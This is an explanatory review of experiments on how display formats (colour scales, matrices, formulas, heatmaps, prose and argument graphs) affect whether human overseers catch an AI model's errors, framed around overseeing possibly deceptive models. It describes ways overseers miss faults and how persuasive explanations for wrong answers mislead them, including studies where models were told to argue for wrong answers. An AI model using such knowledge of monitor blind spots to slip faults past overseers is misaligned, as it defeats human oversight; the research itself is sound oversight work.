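Students correctly rated the flat diagrams as easier. However, students who used the rainbow scale missed far more than those who used the red-to-black scale, yet felt just as confident and efficient. Nine of the ten doctors and researchers the team interviewed before the experiment liked the rainbow best, so choosing the display by user preference would have kept the rainbow.

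The experiment is a limited guide to overseeing AI models because its designers knew which values were dangerous. They chose a scale that highlights those values in red and changes colour near the boundary with normal ones. An overseer who doesn't know what a fault will look like can't tune the colours to it. Even with the tuned scale, students using the best combination still missed some regions, mostly small ones close to that boundary.

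Labarta and colleagues tested explanation heatmaps in three colour scales: blue-white-red, a softer blue-to-red scale called Coolwarm, and Cividis, a scale designed for people with impaired colour vision. People did little better than guess. In Borkin's experiment, by contrast, the students only had to see an answer that was already in the picture. A heatmap showing which parts of an image influenced a classifier may not reveal whether the classifier was right, and changing the colour scale can't add that information.

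In the study by Labarta and colleagues, the 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, most of them colour-blind, were less confident than the others and found the task harder. Contrary to expectation, this gap was wider with Cividis than with the blue-white-red scale. But the p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm are too large for the reported group sizes. This suggests that fewer people saw those two scales, which makes the comparison shaky.

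### Node-link diagrams and matrices

An attribution graph is a node-link diagram: it shows things as points or boxes and the connections between them as lines. The same connections also fit in a matrix, a grid with one row and one column for each node and a mark wherever two nodes are connected. A much simplified version of the Dallas graph would look like this, with influence running from the row to the column:

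| | Texas | Austin |
|---|---|---|
| **Dallas** | ● | ● |
| **capital** | | ● |
| **Texas** | | ● |

A matrix and a diagram of the same graph contain the same information, but they make different questions easy to answer. A reader can find everything that directly influenced "Austin" by going down one column of the matrix. A blank cell shows that the graph has no arrow there, whereas in a crowded diagram the reader must follow many lines to be sure. Tracing the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin is harder in the matrix, because the reader has to find the mark under Texas in the Dallas row, then go to the Texas row and find the mark under Austin.

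Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004), in *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, tested both formats on random graphs with 20, 50 and 100 nodes, each at three densities. The participants' seven tasks were to estimate the number of nodes, estimate the number of links, find the node with the most links, find a node by name, check whether two nodes were linked, look for a common neighbour, and trace a path. In Fekete's (2014) summary of the results, node-link diagrams were preferable for sparse graphs of 20 nodes, and matrices were more readable for dense graphs and for larger ones, except when the task was to trace a path.

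These thresholds are specific to the graphs in the experiment. Even the sparsest random graphs with 100 nodes had several hundred links, enough to tangle a node-link diagram. *Matrices or node-link diagrams* used models of engineering products, in which the links show how one component affects another, and confirmed earlier comparisons. But Ren and colleagues (2019) got a different result in *Understanding Node-Link and Matrix Visualizations of Networks*, which tested 600 people online with a social network of 20 or 50 nodes. People answered faster and more accurately with the node-link diagram than with either of two matrix versions. The difference in speed shrank with practice, so unfamiliarity probably explained part of the matrix's disadvantage.

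Layout matters even within one format. Helen Purchase (1997), in *Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?*, drew the same graphs in different ways and found that crossing lines hindered readers more than the other features she tested, such as bends and a lack of symmetry.

For attribution graphs, these experiments suggest keeping the diagram for tracing the steps of an argument and adding a matrix or sorted list for checking what else fed into a node. This is still a guess, because attribution graphs have features the experiments didn't test. Their arrows differ in strength and follow a natural order from input to output, and their nodes need interpreting before the links mean anything.

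### Missing what one is not looking for

Unlike the people in these experiments, an overseer checking for deception often doesn't know what to look for. *Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. The best-known demonstration with experts is *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe, 2013), in which 24 radiologists searched stacks of chest scans for lung nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer. The last case included a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out as the reader scrolled through the slices. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

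Expertise helped a little, since none of 25 untrained people noticed the gorilla. The gorilla was also not a medical finding, so missing it did not mean the radiologists had failed at the task they were given. But the result shows that a reader can look directly at a large, visible fault without noticing it. A record of which parts of a dashboard an overseer opened or looked at is therefore poor evidence that the overseer checked those parts.

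The same thing happens with charts. In *Jurassic Mark*, Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021) asked people to make a judgement about one set of points in a scatterplot while a second set formed the outline of a dinosaur. When the plot appeared for two and a half seconds, 61% missed the dinosaur. Only 11% missed it when they saw the plot for the same time but had no reason to ignore the second set, so the instructions made the difference. Interpretability tools also direct attention, though less openly. A dashboard that highlights features related to deception draws attention away from everything else, so an overseer who uses it may catch more of the expected faults and fewer of the others.

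Rare faults are harder to catch even when people know exactly what they look like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools among other objects in images resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that most of the increase came from people becoming more reluctant to report a target, while their ability to tell targets from other objects changed little.

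Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same pattern in a working hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

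Experiments in which half the cases are faulty therefore probably overstate the hit rates to expect in real oversight, where faults may be very rare. Two formats might also rank differently when faults are rare, because readers of one might raise their criterion for reporting a fault more than readers of the other.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer, because many misses came from pressing the "nothing here" button too quickly. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with more complex images, similar to baggage scans, being able to correct answers did not prevent most misses. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that their staff inspect, which keeps targets from becoming too rare and lets them measure the hit rate.

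### The line-up test

Overseers can also see patterns that are not there. Anyone who looks through enough plots will find an apparent cluster or trend in one, and an ordinary significance test is hard to apply afterwards because the viewer did not specify in advance what would count as a pattern.

Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, proposed a test modelled on police line-ups. Suppose a researcher plots how strongly a feature fires against prompt length and thinks the points slope upwards. The researcher makes 19 fake plots, each time shuffling the prompt lengths at random to destroy any real relationship. The researcher then hides the real plot among the fakes and asks someone who hasn't seen the data to pick the one that looks most different. If there is no relationship, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking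 the real plot, so picking it is evidence of a relationship at the usual 5% level, whatever the viewer noticed about it.

The test is stronger with several viewers. If five people each look for the real plot among a fresh set of fakes, the probability that three or more pick it by chance is about 0.1%. Showing everyone the same fakes weakens the test, because one fake may happen to be striking and several people may pick it.

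What the test can show depends on how the fakes are made. Shuffling removes every relationship between the two quantities, so a viewer who picks out the real plot has shown that some relationship exists, but not which one or what caused it. For heatmaps, a natural fake is one that the same method produces for a network with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) used such heatmaps and found that some popular methods gave similar pictures for trained and randomised networks. A viewer would have trouble picking out the real one, which is a good reason not to use those heatmaps as evidence of what the trained network had learned.

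Researchers can also use line-ups to compare formats. In *Graphical Tests for Power Comparison of Competing Designs*, Hofmann, Follett and colleagues (2012) drew the same real and fake data in different designs. The better design is the one in which more viewers pick out the real data. This measure is more relevant to oversight than how accurately people read off a percentage, because it counts how often they detect something.

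### Objections to ranking formats

Average rankings of chart types can hide a lot of variation between people. In *The Risks of Ranking*, Davis, Pu and colleagues (2022) repeated the percentage task with 109 people, who each made 1,200 judgements on bar charts, pie charts, stacked bars and bubbles. The average ranking was the traditional one, with bars first and bubbles last, but they estimate that only about 22% of people share that order. Bars are best for 75–80% of people. One participant was most accurate with stacked bars and very poor with bubbles.

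The differences between formats were also small. Bars beat the others by about 2 percentage points, and the error typically differed by about as much from one reader to another. An organisation choosing overseers might therefore gain as much from testing candidates as from redesigning a chart. That conclusion is safest for simple estimates like these, because the choice of display mattered far more in Borkin's experiment, where people had to find things.

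In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop running such ranking studies. They say that people see an image, which depends on the data and on small details of the design as much as on the choice between, say, length and colour. For example, people easily find a Q among Os but struggle to find an O among Qs. Thicker letters make the second search much easier, which no ranking of formats would predict.

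The strongest evidence from Reda and colleagues comes from experiments in which viewers had to find the one colour map out of four that differed. In one experiment, viewers found the odd map most often with a rainbow scale and least often with a smooth scale of blues. This contrasts with Borkin's results, which seem to support researchers' long-standing warnings against rainbow scales. In another experiment, the blues were better when the odd map contained a small local feature, and the rainbow was better when its overall distribution differed. Reda and colleagues suggest that the rainbow divides a smooth surface into bands of colour, which viewers can use to compare overall shapes. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of difference to expect would do well to view the data in both scales.

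One proposal is to test displays on a computer model of early human vision instead of running ranking studies. The model reduces an image to about 1,000 statistics, such as how strongly edges run in each direction at each scale. A simple classifier was trained on these statistics to say which of two scatterplots shows the stronger correlation. It was trained without any human answers, but it needed about the same difference between the plots as people do. If this worked for other displays, a designer could check whether a fault would be visible before recruiting participants.

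So far, though, the researchers have tested the vision model on one task with one kind of chart. They also accept that it leaves out attention, memory and reasoning, so it could not have predicted that radiologists would look straight at a gorilla and fail to notice it. The case against ranking studies also relies on such studies, because experiments comparing colour scales revealed the strengths of the rainbow, and earlier experiments on people supplied the data for checking the model.

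Cleveland and McGill called their ranking a tentative first step and a set of guidelines to use with judgement, which is a more modest claim than some of its users have made. For the task they studied, reading off relative amounts, the advantage of position has held up in the laboratory, online and for most individuals. It is a mistake to treat the ranking as a guide to how well people will find faults, which is a different task.

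These results may not hold for AI agents that oversee other models. Reda and colleagues note that neural networks trained to read charts often judge them differently than people do and perform poorly on unfamiliar ones. Agents that read displays as images therefore need to be tested separately. An agent that receives the scores as numbers can't misread colours, so a tool could give the person a heatmap and the agent a table.

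## Experiments that explain the same prediction as formulas, heatmaps or text

An overseer who sees an explanation of a model's prediction usually has to decide whether to believe the prediction, whereas viewers in most chart-reading experiments only have to find an answer shown in the chart. Several teams have studied the overseer's decision by keeping the prediction the same, changing the explanation, and recording how people respond when the model is wrong.

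### House prices with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and number of bathrooms. In the first experiment, about a fifth of the participants worked without a model. The others also saw a model's prediction, which was the same whichever version of the model they had. The versions differed in whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and in whether people saw its formula or only a closed box. The two-feature formula, in dollars, was

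$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The last apartment was one the researchers had invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms squeezed into 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1,516,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.5 million. The second and third bathrooms account for $700,000 of that, so a careful reader should have gone well below the model. These were the average estimates in the first experiment:

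| | Formula shown | Formula hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $1.48 million | $1.36 million |
| Eight features | $1.38 million | $1.25 million |

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting what the model would do. Their guesses of its predictions for ordinary apartments were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 for people who saw the same model as a closed box. Yet they barely corrected the model's mistake. Explanations are often judged by how well they help people predict a model, but here better prediction was accompanied by worse detection of the mistake.

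The effect is modest compared with the variation between people. Judging by the test statistics, seeing a formula narrowed the gap between people's estimates and the model's by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.34 in a second, where prices were a tenth of the New York level. The invented apartment has no true price, but the first experiment also included a real one, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, that had sold for $649,000. The models predicted $1.1 million or more, and people who saw a formula gave estimates further from the sale price than people who did not.

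In the first experiment, people who saw the formula strayed slightly further from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments. If the formula had simply made them more trusting, they would have stayed closer on those apartments too. They seem to have become worse at telling unusual apartments from ordinary ones.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the formula overloaded people with information, which made them less likely to notice the apartment's strange layout. The other is that participants first had to guess the model's prediction, and their guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. Those who knew the formula guessed high. The others apparently assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and had a more accurate number in view.

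In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and the formula's disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, participants did not make these estimates first, and half of them saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula put the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million and the others put it at $1.32 million. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

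The guess on the screen can't fully explain the disadvantage, because the disadvantage remained after the researchers removed the guess. Overload could explain the effect of the message, but nobody measured where people looked. Overload also doesn't fit well with the table above, in which people who saw the longer formula ended up further from the model's price than people who saw the shorter one. Another possibility is that a short formula makes a wrong price look justified, since the reader can see exactly where the $1.5 million comes from.

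The message worked because the experimenters knew which apartments were strange. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to spot unusual inputs, which would help overseers catch errors on those inputs but not wrong answers to ordinary-looking questions. Overseers could instead give their own answer first, which doesn't require a second model but only works on questions they can answer themselves.

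### One rule written two ways

Showing a formula adds information, so those experiments compared more information with less. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman (2024), in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, came closer to changing only the format. They presented one model in two logically equivalent forms. One was a points score, which adds up numbers and compares the total with a threshold. The other was disjunctive normal form, a list of alternative sets of conditions, any one of which is enough. An invented rule for refusing loans shows the difference:

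| As a points score | As conditions |
|---|---|
| Missed payment: 2 points | Refuse if the applicant has missed a payment, |
| High debt: 1 point | or |
| New account: 1 point | if the applicant has both high debt and a new account |
| Refuse at 2 points or more | |

The points score and the conditions refuse exactly the same applicants, but people in the experiment relied more on the points score and made more costly errors with it. When the researchers replaced the whole-number points with decimals, people behaved much as they did with the conditions.

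In the invented example, using weights of 2.3, 1.2 and 1.1 with a threshold of 2.25 would make the score look more complicated without changing any decision. The result with decimals suggests that people relied on the score because it looked simple, and that the difference between arithmetic and logic mattered less. If so, making a display look simpler could make oversight worse.

In the first two house-price experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula followed the model least on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped them. A complicated display may only make people more suspicious of all predictions, including sound ones, so it would be a mistake to conclude that displays should be awkward.

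### Chest X-rays with heatmaps, text or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with text by asking 85 doctors and medical students to check an AI's readings of chest X-rays. The participants were trained to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, so they had reason to use the AI's advice and knew enough to question it.

Each participant saw 80 images. For each one, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 images in each of four conditions: the suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with text, and with both.

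The same image classifier made all the suggestions, although participants believed they were using four different AI models. The heatmap marked the regions of the X-ray that contributed most to the suggestion. The text came from a language component that the researchers trained on sentences from real radiology reports. This component received the image and the suggested finding and described the evidence for that finding, so its text supported the suggestion even when the suggestion was wrong.

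Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone.

These results are compatible because text also made people less likely to reject good advice. Wrong suggestions were 30% of the cases, so a loss of 6 or 7 points on them is offset by a gain of about 3 points on the other 70%. People agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when its suggestions came with text alone, compared with 63.8% on average in the other conditions. In signal detection terms, text seems mainly to have raised the criterion for rejecting a suggestion, which is a bad trade where missed faults do serious harm.

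### Good explanations for wrong answers

Text did more harm in some cases than in others, depending on the quality of the explanation. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right. For a wrong suggestion, they judged how well the explanation pointed to signs in the image that would be relevant to that finding. Kayser and colleagues then split the explanations into a better and a worse half, which gives four combinations. Each cell of this table has their name for the combination and one of their examples:

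| | Worse explanation | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong** | *Revealing*: the AI wrongly suggests a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanation helps clinicians notice | *Misleading*: the AI wrongly suggests bleeding in the lungs, and the good explanation draws clinicians into agreeing |
| **AI right** | *Confusing*: the AI correctly suggests that the patient has inhaled food or fluid, but the poor explanation puts clinicians off | *Convincing*: the AI correctly suggests pneumonia, and the good explanation supports it |

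In the revealing and convincing cases, the quality of the explanation is a useful clue to whether the AI is right. People were most accurate here with text and heatmap together, scoring 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 higher than with text alone and 4.5 higher than with a heatmap alone. In the misleading and confusing cases, where the quality of the explanation suggests the wrong conclusion, people generally did worse than with no explanation. Accuracy was 4.9 points lower with heatmaps and 3.9 lower with the combination, although the second difference could be chance (p = .06).

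People who saw only text responded less to its quality. When the AI was right and the explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate than people with a heatmap, because they were more willing to agree with the AI despite the poor explanation. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was good, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than people who saw no explanation. An overseer reading a model's deceptive text would be in a similar position, since the text would contain plausible evidence for a false conclusion.

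Ratings of individual explanations suggest why heatmaps were safer. When people rightly rejected the AI's suggestion, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful, but they did not do this for text. A bright patch outside the lungs looks wrong at a glance. Colour is a poor way to show exact amounts, but readers don't need exact amounts to spot this kind of error. A false sentence about a shadow in the left lung reads as smoothly as a true one, so the reader has to check it against the image.

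### How far to trust the X-ray results

Nearly all these differences rest on few cases. Because 70% of the suggestions were correct, each participant saw only about six wrong ones in each condition, and fewer still at each level of explanation quality. The standard of correctness is also imperfect, because it was the majority vote of three radiologists who agreed only moderately, even after the researchers had excluded images on which the radiologists flatly contradicted each other.

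Kayser and colleagues also made many comparisons, and when there is no real effect, on average one comparison in 20 will pass the usual 5% test by chance. They therefore repeated the analysis with a correction that limits the expected share of false positives. Some effects were no longer significant, but the benefit of combining text and heatmap in the revealing and convincing cases remained significant. The two drops with text on wrong advice were significant at the 5% level before correction, so they are less certain than that benefit.

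Later work has mostly tested other comparisons. Labarta and colleagues changed the colours of heatmaps in 2025, and *Perceived System Predictability* compared heatmaps with bar charts in 2026. Neither study repeated the comparison with text, so the figures of 7.3 and 6.2 points are best read as estimates from one experiment with one model.

The participants' preferences do not reveal the problem. On average, they ranked text best and the heatmap worst, below no explanation at all. They also thought the AI with the heatmap was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, though the two were equally accurate. They spent longer on each image with text (42.8 seconds, compared with 39.6 with a heatmap and 36.0 with the suggestion alone), but the extra time did not protect them from wrong advice.

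### Heatmaps and a biased model

Even if heatmaps are safer than text, they may offer little protection compared with no explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked for diagnoses. The AI advice the clinicians received came either from a standard model or from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

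Without AI advice, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The advice changed it as follows:

| | No heatmap | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models' heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray with little bearing on the diagnosis, so an alert reader could have noticed that something was wrong. On average, the heatmaps reduced the damage by only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This interval is compatible with no protection, but also with a benefit as large as the advantage of heatmaps over text in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

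Most of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this way. Clinicians can only spot such a bias from a heatmap if they know roughly where the evidence for a diagnosis should be and treat a mismatch as a reason for doubt. Training them to do this might therefore improve the results more than a better picture would, although the experiment did not test such training. Biased errors are also harder to catch than random ones, because they follow a pattern that can look like expertise. For example, pneumonia is common in old age, so a doctor who sees that diagnosis for an 85-year-old has no immediate reason to object.

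### Explanations of answers about a passage

An overseer of a language model usually checks text, using explanations that are also text. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 136 people to judge an AI's answers to questions about short passages. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. One question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The answer in the passage was "Khagan", but the language model BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty".

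Some groups saw a heatmap over the passage, based on one of two attribution methods (integrated gradients or conservative LRP) or on words that other people had highlighted. Other groups saw only the answer marked in the passage, or no marking. Separate groups saw explanations written by people or by ChatGPT, sentences copied or paraphrased from the passage, or no explanation.

Across all groups, people caught 283 of the 544 wrong answers they saw, or 52%, and wrongly rejected 29 of the 544 right ones, or 5%. Pooling everyone's judgments gives a sensitivity of about 1.7 and a criterion of about 0.8. People could tell right from wrong answers fairly well, but they were reluctant to reject answers, even though they could read every passage and half the answers were wrong.

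Accuracy did not differ significantly between displays among either the heatmap groups or the text groups. It ranged from 72% to 81% among the heatmap groups, and people with no heatmap scored 79%. It ranged from 68% to 77% among the text groups, and people with no explanation scored 73%. Each group had only 15 or 16 people, so a real difference of several points could easily have gone unnoticed. The heatmap and text groups also answered different questions, so their scores don't show which format is better.

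People found heatmaps from integrated gradients less helpful than highlights chosen by humans and took longer with them, yet the group that saw them had the highest accuracy. Pafla and colleagues speculate that the unconvincing highlights made people read the passage more carefully, which would resemble the effect of decimals on the points score. But this group did only about as well as people who saw no heatmap, so the scattered highlights may just have done less harm than the neater ones.

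People who trusted the AI more were also less accurate (a correlation of −0.38). The study's design partly explains this, because distrust is more useful when the AI is wrong half the time.

ChatGPT's explanations also could not reveal how BERT had arrived at its answers, because ChatGPT had no access to BERT's activations. The researchers gave it the passage, the question and BERT's answer, and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Its text could still help a reader check the answer against the passage. Many tools that explain a prediction in prose work in a similar way, and readers can easily mistake their output for a report on the model's reasoning.

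### When agreement looks like accuracy

In *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) asked 375 people to rate the credibility of statements from fact-checking websites on a scale from 1 to 100. One group worked without AI help. The others saw or heard a system's assessment and the reasons for it as text, graphics, speech, or graphics combined with text or speech. People were more accurate with text or speech than with graphics alone, and adding text or speech to the graphics also improved accuracy.

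People may simply have followed the advice more closely when it came in words, both here and in the X-ray experiment, even though the two results look opposite. Robbemond and colleagues built each explanation from values that matched the statement's correct label, such as how many articles supported the statement. The system was in effect always right, so the people who agreed with it most were the most accurate. In the X-ray experiment, the same tendency to agree helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

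A test of explanations needs enough wrong predictions, and separate results for right and wrong ones. Otherwise, a format that makes people agree with the model more can seem to make them better at spotting its errors. Overall scores are most misleading when the model is reliable, because people who accept every prediction score high but catch no errors.

The evidence for pictures is mixed in other tasks. Robbemond and colleagues describe an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues in which people preferred graphics but estimated the reading time of news articles better with text. In another, by Yang and colleagues, visual explanations raised people's trust in a classifier and could also cause over-reliance, persuading them to accept wrong classifications.

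### Separating format from content

These experiments keep the prediction the same, but most of them change more than the format of the explanation:

| Experiment | What participants compared | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Formula shown or hidden | How much people could know about the model |
| Skirzynski and colleagues | Points or conditions | How complicated the model looked |
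| Kayser and colleagues | Heatmap, text, both or neither | What the explanation contained, how the system produced it, and which AI people thought they were using |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heatmap or no heatmap | Whether there was an explanation |
| Pafla and colleagues | Several heatmaps and several texts | Who or what produced the explanation, and the questions in the heatmap and text groups |
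| Robbemond and colleagues | Text, speech, graphics or combinations | How much the explanation repeated, where it combined formats |

The X-ray texts and heatmaps, for instance, contain very different information. A heatmap marks a region but does not name what is there. The text can name a sign, describe its size and severity, and express doubt about it. It can also be wrong about each of these, so it can mislead in more ways than a heatmap can. People may have relied on the text because it was prose, because it was more specific, or because it was written in a radiologist's confident style.

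An experiment could separate these possibilities by turning each heatmap into a sentence with a fixed template, such as "The regions with the highest scores are the lower left lung and the right shoulder." If people still accepted more wrong suggestions with that sentence than with the heatmap, the format would be the cause. If they did not, the extra content of the radiology-style text would be the more likely cause. A second version could keep the content of the radiology-style text and vary only how confidently it is worded.

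Kayser and colleagues suggest that people shown both text and a heatmap drew on the two together to work out when the AI was right. The heatmap and the text came from different parts of the system, so they could conflict. If the text describes the left lung while the heatmap highlights the right shoulder, the reader has a reason to doubt the AI's suggestion. If a designer produced the text by describing the heatmap, the two would nearly always match, and the reader would lose that warning while feeling better informed.

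## Experiments that show a model's reasoning as plain text, structured text or graphs

People usually see a language model's reasoning as text, but a designer can present the same steps as a list, code or a diagram. Reasoning is therefore better suited to comparing formats than the chest X-rays, where the text and heatmaps contained different information. Three experiments measured how often people caught faulty steps in each format. Two found an advantage for graphs on some problems. The third compared only text layouts and found that plain step-by-step text did at least as well as more elaborate layouts.

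These experiments all build their displays from text a model wrote, not from its activations. A graph can make a bad step easier to find, but it omits anything the model didn't write down.

### Planted mistakes in maths solutions

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) analysed how 125 students at two American universities checked solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions of four to seven steps, decided whether each was correct and, if not, typed in the step where it went wrong. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted mistake, each of a different type, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a contradiction between steps.

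One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The room measures 5 feet by 10, so the answer is 50. Suppose a solution turns the 120 inches of length into 12 feet and arrives at 60 (this mistake is invented). Each student used one of four formats, which would show the mistake roughly like this:

| Format | How the mistake appears |
|---|---|
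| Plain text | A sentence in a run of paragraphs: "The length is 120 inches, which is 12 feet" |
| Text with aids | The same sentence as a separate step, with the length in its own colour |
| Code with aids | `length_ft = length_in / 10` |
| Graph with aids | An arrow from a box containing 120 inches to a box containing 12 feet |

Readers still have to know that a foot has 12 inches, whatever the format. Plain text had none of the aids, which were a panel that kept the problem in view, a short summary of its quantities, a fixed colour for each quantity, and buttons for moving through the steps.

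| | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text with aids | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code with aids | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph with aids | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students were significantly better at judging solutions and at finding the faulty step with each aided format than with plain text. The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen graph reader would do better than a randomly chosen plain-text reader about three times in four. No two formats differed significantly in the time students took.

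The verdicts are hard to interpret because nine solutions in ten were faulty. A student who called every solution wrong would score 90%, higher than any group's average. Each student saw only one sound solution, which is too few to measure false alarms well, so we can't tell how much the graph helped students distinguish faulty solutions from sound ones and how much it just made them more suspicious. Graph readers did catch more of the faulty solutions, though. Even if all of them had accepted the sound solution and all the plain-text readers had rejected it, graph readers would have caught 84% of the faulty solutions and plain-text readers 82%.

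Localisation is stronger evidence, because a suspicious student still has to work out which step to name. A student who guessed would be right only once in four to seven tries. The gap between the graph and plain text was also wider here, at 19 percentage points.

Text with the same aids closed most of that gap without a graph, recovering 7 of the 12 points in verdicts and 13 of the 19 in localisation. The remaining differences between the aided formats were not significant, at least for verdicts. Readers of the graph also had some explanatory text under it, so they did not rely on the diagram alone.

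Zhou and colleagues report the same overall result (H = 13.12, p = .004) for verdicts, localisation and time. Three different sets of measurements are very unlikely to produce identical statistics, so at least two of these results are probably copying mistakes. The evidence for the aided formats comes from the tests that compare each format with plain text, and those have different values.

### One argument as a graph and as text

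In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only the format. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 set out the case for an answer as an argument map, which records the premises, the intermediate conclusions and whether each one supports or counts against another. They then produced a graph and a text from the same map.

In the graph, each statement is a box, and the colour of each line shows whether it represents support or objection. The boxes contain only a few key words, because people who tried an early version complained that full sentences made the graph feel like reading the text again. Readers can point at a box to see the full sentence, and they can fold branches away. The text version contains the same sentences under headings and bullet points, so the two versions give the same information only to a reader who points at every box.

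The 204 participants, recruited online, each worked with one format and one kind of problem. Some solved verbal puzzles, such as using a list of a person's activities that day to work out when they could have visited a park, or keeping track of seven objects as people swap them. Others solved visual puzzles, choosing the shape that completes a grid. Each person answered 15 questions, first alone and then again after reading the model's argument for an answer. On five questions, the model argued for a wrong answer because the researchers had told it to.

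Wang and colleagues use "over-trust" for following a wrong answer and "under-trust" for rejecting a right one. Over-trust is the share of faults missed (100% minus the hit rate), and under-trust is the false-alarm rate. Error correction is a stricter measure than avoiding over-trust because the person must also give the right answer. The table shows the rate with the graph minus the rate with text, in percentage points. Figures marked "about" follow from the statistical model's coefficients.

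| Graph minus text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | −14.4 | about +11 (not significant) |
| Under-trust | about +3 | +18.6 |
| Error correction | +12.7 | −23.3 |

On verbal puzzles, people with the graph followed fewer wrong answers and rejected only slightly more right ones. This suggests they became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. On visual puzzles, the graph made people reject many more right answers without helping them spot wrong ones, so it seems to have made them worse at telling the two apart.

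On verbal puzzles, the graph helped most on hard questions, where it cut over-trust by 19.9 points and raised error correction by 18.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that it didn't help on easy questions, but each person saw only one easy question with a wrong answer. If the overall drop in over-trust of 14.4 points gives easy and hard questions equal weight, over-trust fell by about 9 points on easy questions. This may be a real benefit that was too small to detect with so little data.

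Having only four hard questions with wrong answers is a wider problem, because the analysis allows for differences between people but not between questions. If one of those questions suited the graph especially well, the result could look more general than it is.

The graph also seems to have helped some people more than others. On verbal puzzles, people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking followed wrong answers 19.5 points less often with the graph, while the rest showed no reliable difference. But across both kinds of puzzle, the more people enjoyed such thinking, the more the graph also led them to reject right answers. They may therefore have done better partly because the graph made them more willing to reject the model's answers, right or wrong.

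### Six layouts of text

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of laying out reasoning as text. They prompted GPT-5 in a different way for each:

- **Step by step:** the model reasons through the problem in order.
- **Direct answer:** the model answers without a request to reason first.
- **Several attempts:** the model solves the problem repeatedly and takes the most common answer.
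- **Plan first:** the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- **Subquestions:** the model splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in turn.
- **Template:** the model applies a stored general method to the problem.

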